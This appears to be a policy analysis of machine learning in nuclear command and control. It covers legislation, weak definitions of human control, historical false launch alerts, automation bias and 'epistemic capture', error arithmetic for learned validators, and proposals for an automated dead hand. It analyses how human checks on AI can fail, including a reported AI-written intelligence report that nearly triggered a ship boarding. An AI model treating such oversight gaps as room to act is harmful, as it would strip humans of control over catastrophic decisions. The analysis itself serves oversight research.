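By contrast, a bill introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand defines "high-consequence" AI applications to include any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications (text from Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). A relay or a validator would be covered even if no one considered its output a decision. The bill would also ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which could affect a generator that filled in targets after the President had chosen a plan. The committee left the targeting ban out of its draft.

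Other parts of the committee's text would require human supervision of military AI, ways to intervene or shut a system down, and a central record of failures and near misses. These requirements would apply to software that handles launch messages only if the final law covers it. The committee assigned the job of confirming that covered systems work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the same technologies. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the bill would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents.

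The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a provision for a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The programme could record the failure of a learned component in the signal path, but it would not prevent such components from being used there. MeriTalk's account mentions no nuclear prohibition, so the Senate's ban might not survive negotiations between the chambers.

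The Senate had not begun debating the bill when the House voted on it. A motion to start debate had failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46 because of disagreements over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, not AI. The bill was still unfinished in mid-November, and Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to resolve it at the same time as the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. On the latest public evidence, no nuclear AI provision from the fiscal 2027 bill has become law, and section 1638 remains the most specific statute on the subject.

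### Should the pledges be more precise?

Critics of the existing pledges want them to describe what people and machines may do. *AI and Nuclear Command*, in the November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine, calls for security agreements that turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, has published a warning that the United States, China and Russia have not agreed on what meaningful human control means in operational terms.

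The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a more specific proposal from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two governments to adopt a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he argues, they could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

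His concern applies to the enabling path. Suppose two governments promise that a human will control every launch. In one country, an officer compares each order with what the leader said. In the other, an officer approves an order after a screen shows that a learned validator has accepted it. Both governments can say they have kept their promise, but only the first officer has evidence that does not come from the machine. Either officer might still fail to stop a false order in practice. A useful definition of human control would at least have to specify which step needs a person and what that person must be able to check.

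Even the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals would not cover most of the path. Jiang suggests a red line against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, but AI could relay or validate an order without crossing it. He also wants to stop AI from autonomously attacking the other side's nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems. These last two rules address attacks by a rival's AI and would not restrict AI components that a command system's own engineers install.

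Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could explain a malfunction before the other mistook it for an attack. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing crisis line, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

The experts published their proposals shortly before President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, and neither government had publicly endorsed them. After the summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a bilateral "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Such a channel could help in a crisis, but it does not limit what either country installs in its own command system.

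One reasonable argument for leaving pledges general is that governments with very different command systems have been able to endorse human control partly because nobody asked them to define it. Russia's position shows how hard agreeing on a definition could be. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it supported human control as an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. In principle a shared definition would answer that objection, but Russia would first have to agree to negotiate one. Lin recommends that governments judge the risks of AI within a country's broader nuclear posture, which is also a reason not to set a single detailed rule for everyone.

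Detailed rules can also become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues find it understandable that Congress left AI performance thresholds out of the fiscal 2026 act, since they might soon be obsolete and then hard to change. A rule that is too broad might exclude something useful. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that when a President has only minutes to decide, an AI tool could help him weigh the likely damage from different options more carefully than he can today. A strict ban on AI in "informing" the decision would rule out such a tool.

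These arguments are strongest for decision support, where the possible tools are varied and change quickly, and weaker for the enabling path, whose main steps have stayed the same for decades. For example, a rule that no learned component may release authorization codes would mean the same thing whatever kind of model engineers used, and it would not restrict decision support. Governments could therefore keep the general principle and add a few precise limits where a false order would be most dangerous.

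### Could anyone check?

Satellite images can be used to count missile silos but not to identify the software running in a command post. A computer looks the same from outside whether it uses rules that people wrote or a trained network. Foreign inspectors would need access to the programs and equipment that carry launch orders, and that access could also teach a rival how to block those orders. Even if a government allowed an inspection, its engineers could install a different model the next day. Lin includes the difficulty of international verification among his five proposed principles for using AI with nuclear weapons.

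According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and were not actively discussing how to enforce human control. For now, other countries have to take each government at its word. Governments may be less tempted to break a pledge of human control than a treaty that limits warheads, because a component that sends false orders endangers the country that installed it. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might accept that danger, and a rival would have no reliable way to find out.

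Oversight within one country is more practical. Members of Congress and their staff with the right clearances could ask the Pentagon to list every learned component that writes, carries or checks a nuclear order, and to explain what each one can do without human approval. Section 1638 does not require the Pentagon to keep such a list.

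## When does a human check stop a valid but mistaken order?

To stop a mistaken launch order that has passed every technical check, a person needs information from outside the channel that delivered it, enough suspicion to look for that information, time to act on it, and permission to refuse. Missile crews have little of any of these. Officers who speak to the President directly have more, so a check near the start of the path is more useful than one at the end. The best-documented example of an authenticated mistake sent over a trusted channel comes from civil defence.

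### The alert of 20 February 1971

On a Saturday morning in February 1971, an operator with fifteen years' experience at the National Emergency Warning Center in Colorado meant to send the weekly test to American radio and television stations, but fed the wrong paper tape into his machine. The stations received an alert in the name of President Nixon, who had not ordered it, telling them to stop normal broadcasting at once, as they would in a nuclear attack. Flawn Williams, who was working at a small Chicago television station, recalls opening a sealed envelope with shaking hands and finding that the code word in the message, "hatefulness", was the right one for that day.

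The code word correctly showed that the Warning Center had sent the message, but it was no evidence that the President had given an order.

Williams immediately had reason to doubt the alert because it arrived at about the time of the usual test. But he also realized that an enemy might choose that moment to attack, because everyone would assume the warning was a mistake. An engineer checked the other Chicago channels and found ordinary Saturday programmes on all of them, but those stations might not have noticed the message yet. Williams and his colleagues took their station off the air. When they reached the local office of the Associated Press, whose wire had carried the alert, the staff had not seen it.

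Other stations reacted differently. According to Engineering Radio, a broadcasting website, WOWO followed the procedure and interrupted its programmes. WTIC established that the alert was an error and carried on as normal, according to the WTIC Alumni Site.

The Associated Press explained the mistake after 17 minutes, and the Warning Center then sent a cancellation without the required code word. Another cancellation used the code word for starting an alert. Williams and his colleagues began to suspect that an enemy had taken over the news wires. A correctly coded cancellation arrived only about 40 minutes after the original message. For more than 20 minutes, stations that relied strictly on the codes had reason to reject the correction and believe the alert.

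Williams reports that fewer than half of American stations checked whether the alert was authentic, and fewer than a tenth went off the air. Most either missed it or assumed it was a mistake. They got the right result that morning, but they would have treated a real order the same way, so their inaction is poor evidence that human checks work.

Investigators dealt with the cause by having the Warning Center move the real warning tape from beside the test tape to a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter, according to a short radio essay by the historian Steve Hoffbeck (2020).

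### The disputed order on Okinawa

The second case, if it happened, is much closer to the subject. John Bordne, a former Air Force missile mechanic, says that crews on Okinawa received a launch order by mistake on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The Japanese news agency Kyodo published his account in 2015 as *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*.

In The Intercept's version, *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015), the coded order matched everything the crew held. Captain William Bassett doubted it because American forces were at DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of readiness, and he understood that a launch required the highest. In Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*, Bordne gives two more reasons for doubt: only one of the crew's four missiles had a target in Russia, and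 the major who sent the order had not sounded upset. Bassett asked the major to confirm or cancel the order, and the major nervously cancelled it. Meanwhile, a lieutenant in charge of another crew had decided to launch, and Bassett sent two armed men to stop him.

Bruce Blair, a nuclear security expert at Princeton, considered Bordne credible, and Kyodo reported that an unnamed crew member had confirmed the order. But Stars and Stripes traced that man, who said he had been in another room and knew nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him decades later. Six other airmen who served at the Okinawa sites disputed the story, and Air Force historians found no record of the incident.

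George Mindling, a veteran of the same missile programme in Germany, had heard Bordne's account years earlier and left it out of a book because he could not corroborate it. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025) found no evidence that Pacific forces had reached DEFCON 2. He adds that these missiles were on quick-reaction alert whatever the DEFCON level, which would undermine Bassett's main reason for doubt. He also quotes an officer, stationed on Okinawa from 1965, who says that crews there had no launch keys and did not know their targets. Practice could have changed since 1962, but Dave Cooper, who served on an Okinawa launch crew that year, also told *Stars and Stripes* that Bordne could not have known the targets.

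The political scientist Scott Sagan told Stars and Stripes that the story's absence from official records would not disprove it, because organizations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. Mindling himself allows that something unusual may have happened that day. But the evidence is mostly against Bordne's version, so it should not count as a known case of a crew refusing a valid order.

The Bassett story is still useful as a description of what a crew might notice. He would have learned the alert level by a separate route, and the call to the major would have checked the order against the sender's memory. Such a call can expose an accidental error, but it would not catch a sender who meant to deceive, or a learned component that both wrote the order and answered the query. The lieutenant in the story had the same order at the same alert level as Bassett, yet he chose to launch.

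### Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane President. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

Broadcasters in 1971 had to decide whether the President had given an order. Hering asked a harder question, which was whether he should obey an order that the President had in fact given. Perfect authentication would not have settled it, because whether the order is lawful depends on facts that never reach the crew, such as what the President knew, what his advisers told him and what the attack was for.

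The American system leaves doubts about an order's legality to the senior officers who speak to the President, and expects crews to trust that those officers have done their job. That may be reasonable, since a crew underground can't easily judge whether a war is legal, but it leaves crews with no practised way of questioning an authenticated order. A machine-learning component in the signal path would give them another reason to need one, because they could receive the same valid message whether the order was unlawful, forged or the result of a machine's mistake.

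### Four conditions for a useful check

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes clear why the source of the information matters so much. Let *O* be the odds that an order is false before an officer sees some new piece of evidence, *E*. Afterwards the odds should be

*O* × P(*E* if the order is false) / P(*E* if the order is genuine).

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and the new evidence is a screen that reads "order validated". If the display comes from the component that made the mistake, it will show the same message for a false order as for a genuine one. The message is equally probable in both cases, so seeing it does not change the officer's odds.

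Suppose the officer instead asks a colleague who heard the President speak, and the colleague says the President gave no such order. Assume that the colleague would say this for 95 per cent of false orders and, through mishearing or confusion, for one genuine order in 1,000. The denial is then very strong evidence, multiplying the odds that the order is false by 950, but it only raises them from 1 in 1,000 to roughly even. An officer who starts with great trust in the channel may still be unsure after a witness has contradicted it.

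These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more widely. Evidence that passes through the suspect component is worth little, and good evidence from elsewhere may not outweigh the channel's reputation.

Information is only the first condition. The officer must also notice the conflict, have time to resolve it and have the authority to stop the order. If *i* is the probability that independent information is available, and *n*, *t* and *a* are the probabilities of meeting the other three conditions, each given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of stopping a false order is

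*q* = *i* × *n* × *t* × *a*.

With each at 0.8, *q* is only 0.41. If any is zero, the check is useless however high the others are.

In 1971, Williams's station waited 17 minutes for an explanation from the Associated Press. A President facing an incoming attack might have less than 10 minutes to decide, so information that would settle the matter could arrive too late even if it existed.

A rule that permits refusal is not enough to give an officer the authority to refuse. Mindling points out that if the order on Okinawa had been real, anyone trying to prevent the launch would have counted as an enemy and might have been shot at. Hering lost his career over a question he asked in training. An officer who expects such consequences may comply despite serious doubts.

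A missile crew does badly on nearly every condition because it has little besides the message and no discretion. The officers in the President's conference could catch a generator's error by comparing his words with the outgoing message, but they could not catch an error that a component introduced later. To catch a later error, someone would have to compare what the forces received with what the President ordered, over a route the component did not control.

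### Originating, confirming and vetoing

A person in the loop can have quite different roles. They might originate the order and use the machine only to carry it. They might have to confirm an order the machine has prepared before it takes effect. Or they might be able to veto a machine's order that would otherwise go ahead.

Having a person originate the order protects best against a component that invents one, because no order exists until someone decides to give it. It protects less against a component that alters the order afterwards, and not at all against the person's own slips. The operator who chose the wrong tape in 1971 made such a slip while originating a message.

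If the person does nothing, an order that needs confirmation stops, while an order subject to veto goes ahead. Suppose a machine has prepared a false order, the person has time to check only half of all orders, and a proper check catches nine false orders in ten. To keep the example simple, assume people never reject a genuine order they have had time to check.

| What the person does | False orders that get through | Genuine orders lost for lack of time |
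|---|---|---|
| Confirms, and refuses when there is no time to check | 5% | 50% |
| Confirms, but approves when there is no time to check | 55% | None |
| Can only veto | 55% | None |

Requiring a person to confirm an order is much safer than allowing them to veto it only if they withhold approval when they cannot check the order. If officers approve by default under time pressure, the two arrangements perform identically. Approval by default may still satisfy a rule that requires positive human action, because the officer has to press a button.

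Withholding approval would block half of the genuine orders in this example. Commanders would be unlikely to tolerate that, so officers would face pressure to approve. An outside observer who knew only that a human confirmed every order could not tell how much protection that gave. A second confirming officer would help, as the two-person rule intends, but not if both officers relied on the same screen.

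### How far people defer to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It can lead people to follow a wrong instruction, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both in a 2024 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified a target in an imaginary military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. A secondary summary, *Automation bias rates in military AI decision-making scenarios* (2026), puts the rate of switching to the AI's answer at 25 to 29 per cent among people with moderate exposure to AI, the group most inclined to over-rely on it.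 People with the least exposure tended to distrust the algorithm, and those with extensive experience relied on it in a more balanced way. Switching is sensible when the advice is right, so these figures are not error rates.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to either kind of error and adjusted their trust in the algorithm better. This is encouraging because many people had expected the pressure to act fast to make military officers especially prone to these errors.

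The comparison cannot establish that military training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited completed the survey. They took it in May 2025, after Horowitz and Kahn had published the public results, and young people generally may have had more experience of AI by then. The cadets also answered a questionnaire, typically in 12 minutes, with only a little course credit at stake.

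The experiment differs most from the enabling path in how often the machine errs. Participants in a survey of this kind can expect some bad advice, but a validator good enough to be considered for the path would almost always be right. That may make people more likely to accept its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

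If a validator made one mistake per million messages, an officer who saw 1,000 messages a year would encounter a mistake about once in a thousand years. The officer would probably see none in a whole career, and would learn that it was safe to agree with the validator. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the underlying difficulty, that systems which lighten people's mental load also encourage them to hand over their judgement.

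*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is more hopeful, suggesting that automation bias may decline as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. This need not conflict with Lyell and Coiera. People could become more cautious after using many systems that fail in different ways, but complacent after years with one system that never visibly fails. A launch officer might well have both kinds of experience, and it is hard to predict which would have more influence.

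### The Chinese ship

These experiments tested advice on identifying a target. Language models can produce a complete, well-written document in the expected format, which is harder to question than such advice. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel earlier that year because of such a document.

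Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives more of CNN's account, which relied on four anonymous sources. An analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and officials who received it treated it like any other. Armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were in the air when other officials looked more closely, found that AI had helped to write the report, and stopped the operation.

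Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Japanese magazine article on the military risks of US–Chinese AI rivalry, describes this as both a success for the human in the loop and a sign of serious vulnerability. Both judgements seem right, because people did stop the operation, but only minutes before it began and after several others had accepted the report.

The officials eventually met all four conditions: they could look for corroboration, they did look, the ship was slow enough to give them time, and they had the authority to call off the boarding. A missile crew with a false order would have none of these advantages to the same degree. The standard format also contributed to the mistake, because readers could not see that a chatbot had produced the conclusion. A launch order has a standard format by design, so a crew could not tell whether a learned component had written it.

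One success also does not show how often such checks work, because mistakes that nobody catches are much less likely to become public as AI errors.

### Epistemic capture

In his September 2026 remarks, Shanahan warned that the most advanced AI models bring "epistemic capture", a danger more insidious than automation bias. The term fits his wider concern about AI that shapes commanders' beliefs. An officer with automation bias trusts the machine's answer too much, but one whose whole picture of events comes from machines could distrust the answer, check it carefully and still approve it, because the evidence for the check also came from machines.

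A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks uses the term "triage trap" for AI that filters the options before a commander sees them, so that some never appear. The article distinguishes this from automation bias, which affects how people weigh the options they do see. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) raises the question of who decides which data streams and threats reach the screen, and notes that commercial companies increasingly help to do so. Pfaff (2026), in a military monograph, argues that AI spreads thinking across a network of people, data, models and institutions. If so, it may be unclear which person was supposed to notice an error.

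On the enabling path, the danger would be greatest for the officers otherwise best placed to check the order. Suppose a learned component drafts the launch order and an officer compares the draft with a transcript of what the President said. If the same model produced the transcript, the same transcription error could appear in both, so the two would match and the procedure would look exactly like an independent check. The officer could avoid this by relying on what they heard themselves, but an organization that values efficiency might consider the transcript more reliable than memory.

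Time pressure would make such dependence harder to avoid. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much if AI has shortened decision time so much that people must rely on it to keep up. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. An officer swamped with reports is less likely to notice the one that contradicts an order.

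Epistemic capture is a plausible risk, but nobody has yet measured how often it happens or how strong it is. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders have far too much confidence in their own judgement to defer to an AI on a nuclear launch. It also cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

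That fairly answers the fear that a President would knowingly hand the decision to a machine. It is less convincing about epistemic capture, which can happen without anyone knowingly deferring to one. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship may have been as sceptical of AI as everyone else, but they thought they were reading ordinary intelligence.

### When a machine can check the person

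People also make mistakes that machines could catch. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues this for early warning. AI might compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier missiles, or detect that a sensor is behaving oddly and that the attack it reports may not be real. This could be valuable because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. These tools would be used before the President decides, but the same reasoning can apply to the path that carries the order afterward.

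A simple program might well have stopped the 1971 alert by holding any real warning sent at the hour of a scheduled test until a second person confirmed it. In 2018, according to Williams, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency failed to hear the word "exercise" in a recorded message and warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile. This happened during a shift change, when people are easily distracted. Distraction would not affect software that checks for a marker, and neither check would need machine learning.

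Another of Williams's examples better supports using learned systems. Also in 2018, the National Weather Service sent out a tsunami test message. The text identified it as a test, but the computer codes marked it as a real warning, and the forecasting company AccuWeather passed it to customers as real. A language model that read the text could probably have spotted the contradiction. Many automated systems check the codes but not the meaning, and a learned component might fill that gap faster than any person could. However, a false launch order might contain no contradiction for it to find.

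A machine check also works only if crews keep paying attention to its warnings. Suppose a machine-learning component warns about 99 per cent of mistaken messages and wrongly warns about 1 per cent of correct ones. If one message in 1,000 is mistaken, only about 9 per cent of the warnings will be right. If one in a million is mistaken, only about one warning in 10,000 will be right, and crews will soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

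People can also reject a machine's correct output for other reasons. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

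## How does an AI component change the balance between "always" and "never"?

With the same accuracy, a learned component on the enabling path could make false enables a hundred times rarer or ten thousand times more common. The outcome depends on whether an order must pass both the component and the existing path, or whether passing either one is enough. Governments faced the same choice long before machine learning, when they decided whether to put coded locks on weapons and who or what could act for a dead leader.

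### Both must agree, or either suffices

Suppose, for illustration, that the existing path has a one-in-a-million chance of delivering an enabling signal on an occasion when nobody has given an order, and a one-in-1,000 chance of failing to deliver a genuine order. Engineers add a learned component that judges whether an order is genuine. It accepts a false order one time in 100 and rejects a genuine order one time in 100, and its errors are independent of the path's errors.

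If both must agree, a false enable requires both to err, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. A genuine order gets through only if neither errs, so the chance of a false deny is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99, or about 1.1 per cent. If approval from either is enough, a genuine order fails only when both err, which has a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. But the component can then cause a false enable alone, which raises the chance of one to about 1 per cent.

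Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the component might repeat the path's errors if both relied on the same codes or transcript. The table includes the extreme case in which the component makes every error the path makes but still errs one time in 100 overall.

| Arrangement | Errors | False enable | False deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing path alone | – | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
| Both must agree | Independent | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1% |
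| Both must agree | Component repeats the path's | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0% |
| Either suffices | Independent | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| Either suffices | Component repeats the path's | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Correlated errors can therefore remove the whole benefit of each arrangement while leaving almost all of its drawback. Partial correlation also removes much of the benefit. If the component and the existing path must agree, and the component accepts half of the false orders that fool the existing path, the chance of a false enable is 5 × 10⁻⁷, fifty times what it would be if their errors were independent.

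Engineers often use a majority vote among three checkers to reduce both kinds of error, but this works poorly when one checker is much better than the others. If the existing path votes with two learned components of this quality, the two components can outvote the path. Even if they err independently, the chance of a false enable rises to about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the chance with the path alone. If they are copies of one model, the chance rises to 1 per cent.

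The "never" requirement also applies every day, while the "always" requirement applies only when the President gives an order. If each day counts as one occasion, the existing path would produce a false enable about once in 2,700 years, and the either-suffices arrangement would produce one about once in 100 days. Nobody would knowingly install such a poor component that way, but even one that erred once in 100,000 days would make false enables eleven times as common as on the existing path.

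A government could weigh the two errors by multiplying the harm of each by the number of occasions on which it might happen. Let *W* be this product for false enables divided by the product for false denies. In this example, requiring both to agree reduces total expected harm only if *W* is above about 10,000, and letting either suffice reduces it only if *W* is below about 0.1. Between those values, the government would do best to leave the component out.

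In peacetime *W* is probably very large, because thousands of days pass without an order for every order that might come. In a nuclear crisis an order becomes much more likely and *W* falls, so a government might want different arrangements in peace and war.

### Coded locks and delegated authority

With a permissive action link, a crew can fire a weapon only if it is willing to and has the code. The lock makes it less likely that a weapon will be enabled without a genuine order, but a genuine order can now fail because the code does not arrive.

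Narang (2020) describes the ideal control as one that requires the highest political authority to enable a weapon at the moment of deciding to use it. Communications are too vulnerable in war for this to be practical, so governments adopted locks that delay the people holding the weapons until someone removes the restriction. After that, those people control the weapons' use. An article in War on the Rocks criticizes the American system for concentrating on preventing unauthorized use before the President authorizes anything. It argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike.

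In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand to "always" and "never", that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. They examine pre-delegation, in which a President authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances. President Eisenhower did this in 1957, and up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his administration and Gerald Ford's. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remains.

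Pre-delegation follows the either-suffices rule, since an order can come from the President or from a commander. It keeps retaliation possible if an attack kills the President, and Feaver and Geers describe it as essentially free compared with building communications that could survive anything. A lock that the commander could not open would defeat the purpose of pre-delegation, so the commander must hold everything needed to give a legitimate order. The commander could then also give an unauthorized order that looks authorized to everyone further down the chain. The same would be true of a learned component that could act when the President could not.

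The risk depends on who holds the authority. General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, believed he held it in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

The best-known dispute about how the American military balanced these demands is over the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, the Princeton expert who found the Okinawa story credible, served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and was a Minuteman launch officer, according to the National Park Service. He claimed that until 1977 the code was all zeros and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force told Congress such a code had never been used to enable a Minuteman.

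In his reply, Blair (2015) quotes a 1973 technical manual that gives zeros as the setting under normal conditions. That does not quite prove his claim, because a launch is not a normal condition, and for the launch itself he relies on later pages of the manual and on crews' experience. Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 is better evidence. It records a decision to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the code from them and sending it with the launch order instead. Whatever the digits were, the crews had evidently held the code they needed until then, so the lock did little to stop a crew that wanted to launch without orders.

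According to Blair, the command changed its mind because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crew members. Each would be on duty more often, so to give them some relief, the command would let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. A code from outside would compensate for relaxing the two-person rule. On this account, the stronger safeguard against unauthorized launch came from a staffing problem rather than a new judgement about the risk.

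A learned validator could also be installed but provide little protection against false orders. Engineers can usually adjust how readily such a component rejects orders. If commanders worried that it would block genuine orders, they could set it to accept nearly everything, and inspectors would still find a validator on the path.

The National Security Agency and STRATCOM provide the codes needed to enable and launch a Minuteman III, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, which quotes an officer who says the weapon system has "no single points of failure". A learned component that every order had to pass through would add a single point of failure to the path between the order and the weapon system.

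### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was meant to get a launch order to Soviet missiles after an attack had destroyed the leadership. It entered combat duty in 1985, after Colonel Valery Yarynich had fixed its problems, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives the fullest recent account in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). He writes that in peacetime, Soviet combat systems could not physically carry out a launch order. If leaders suspected an attack, they could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order and authorized at least one reserve command post to issue it. The preliminary command did not launch anything, so leaders could send it without being certain of an attack. The reserve post could issue the launch order only after several conditions were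 met. Special rockets would then transmit the order to the missile silos from the air.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gives a more alarming description, based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. American officials corroborated key details.

| Step | Blair | Podvig |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The General Staff sends a message containing part of the unlock codes | The national leadership must authorize the preliminary command |
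| Checking conditions | Devices detect lost communications and nearby nuclear explosions | The reserve post confirms explosions and the loss of the leadership and the General Staff's command post |
| Ordering a launch | The equipment forms the order, while a small team carries out mechanical procedures | Someone in the chain of command still assesses the situation |
| Carrying out the order | Rockets transmit it and missiles fire without local crews | Rockets send it directly to silos, bypassing intermediate commanders |

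The two accounts largely agree about the automated relay. As evidence for it, Blair cites a Soviet exercise on 13 November 1984, in which a rocket passed a launch order to a distant missile, which then flew to a test range. The exercise is weaker evidence about who would have decided to launch in a war, because the General Staff had started the exercise.

Accounts conflict mainly over whether a person had to decide once the conditions held. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have announced to the adversary in a crisis. The leadership did not support the idea, and the system never operated that way. Schwartz and Horowitz, two political scientists whose experiments appear below, similarly describe authority passing to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The documents make Podvig's account better supported,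 but he acknowledges that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators had, so their presence doesn't establish that they had much real choice.

Perimeter followed the either-suffices rule in relation to the ordinary chain of command. The Soviet designers limited the danger by keeping it inactive in peacetime and requiring several conditions to hold together, but those conditions were not independent. One accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might have set off the detectors and cut communications at once. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion because it could be an accident. An officer at the reserve post could consider that possibility, but an automatic device could allow for it only if its designers had thought of it. RAND, an American research institute, treats a false indication by Dead Hand as one of three main pathways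 to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

Some of the people behind Perimeter believed it made a mistaken war less likely. According to *Wired*, as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet source said its purpose was to restrain their own leaders. A leader who knew retaliation was certain could wait to find out whether a warning was real. This is a serious argument, since a system with a small risk of a false enable could still reduce the total risk if it prevented enough hasty launches. But both men had reason to think well of the system, and it is not known to have restrained anyone.

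Perimeter reportedly remains in use. Russian Defense Policy, a website that follows the Russian military, quotes General Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, as saying that the system works and has improved. He added that a first strike would leave few missiles for it to launch, a limit that remains even if an automated relay preserves the launch order.

### The debate over an American dead hand

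Lowther and McGiffin argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that new Russian and Chinese weapons may leave a President too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might take only six minutes to arrive. Under their proposal, AI would detect an attack, then choose and order a response that the President had approved in advance.

Lowther and McGiffin say their system would go well beyond Perimeter, because the AI would assess the threat and determine the response. It could also act earlier, while missiles were still in flight, whereas Perimeter needed evidence of nuclear explosions. The training tape that caused the 1979 false alarm could not have met Perimeter's conditions, but it could have led an AI that relied on warning data to launch. That launch would have been a false enable, because the President would have approved a response only to a real attack.

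The fear behind the proposal is reasonable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think a government might automate nuclear use if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike (decapitation), or being suddenly defeated in a conventional war that AI had sped up. They still think most leaders are unlikely to do so.

Lowther and McGiffin are more hesitant than their title suggests. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized their solution as giving AI "control over the launch button", but they say that building such a system is not their primary concern. They want the United States to address the loss of time in some way. They also acknowledge that AI fails often and that nuclear war offers no repeated games from which it could learn. At one point they suggest it may be best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose among planned options, a much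 smaller role than directing the forces. Their follow-up five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks, presents AI as a partial answer. They say nobody knows whether the present system would let a President make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate.

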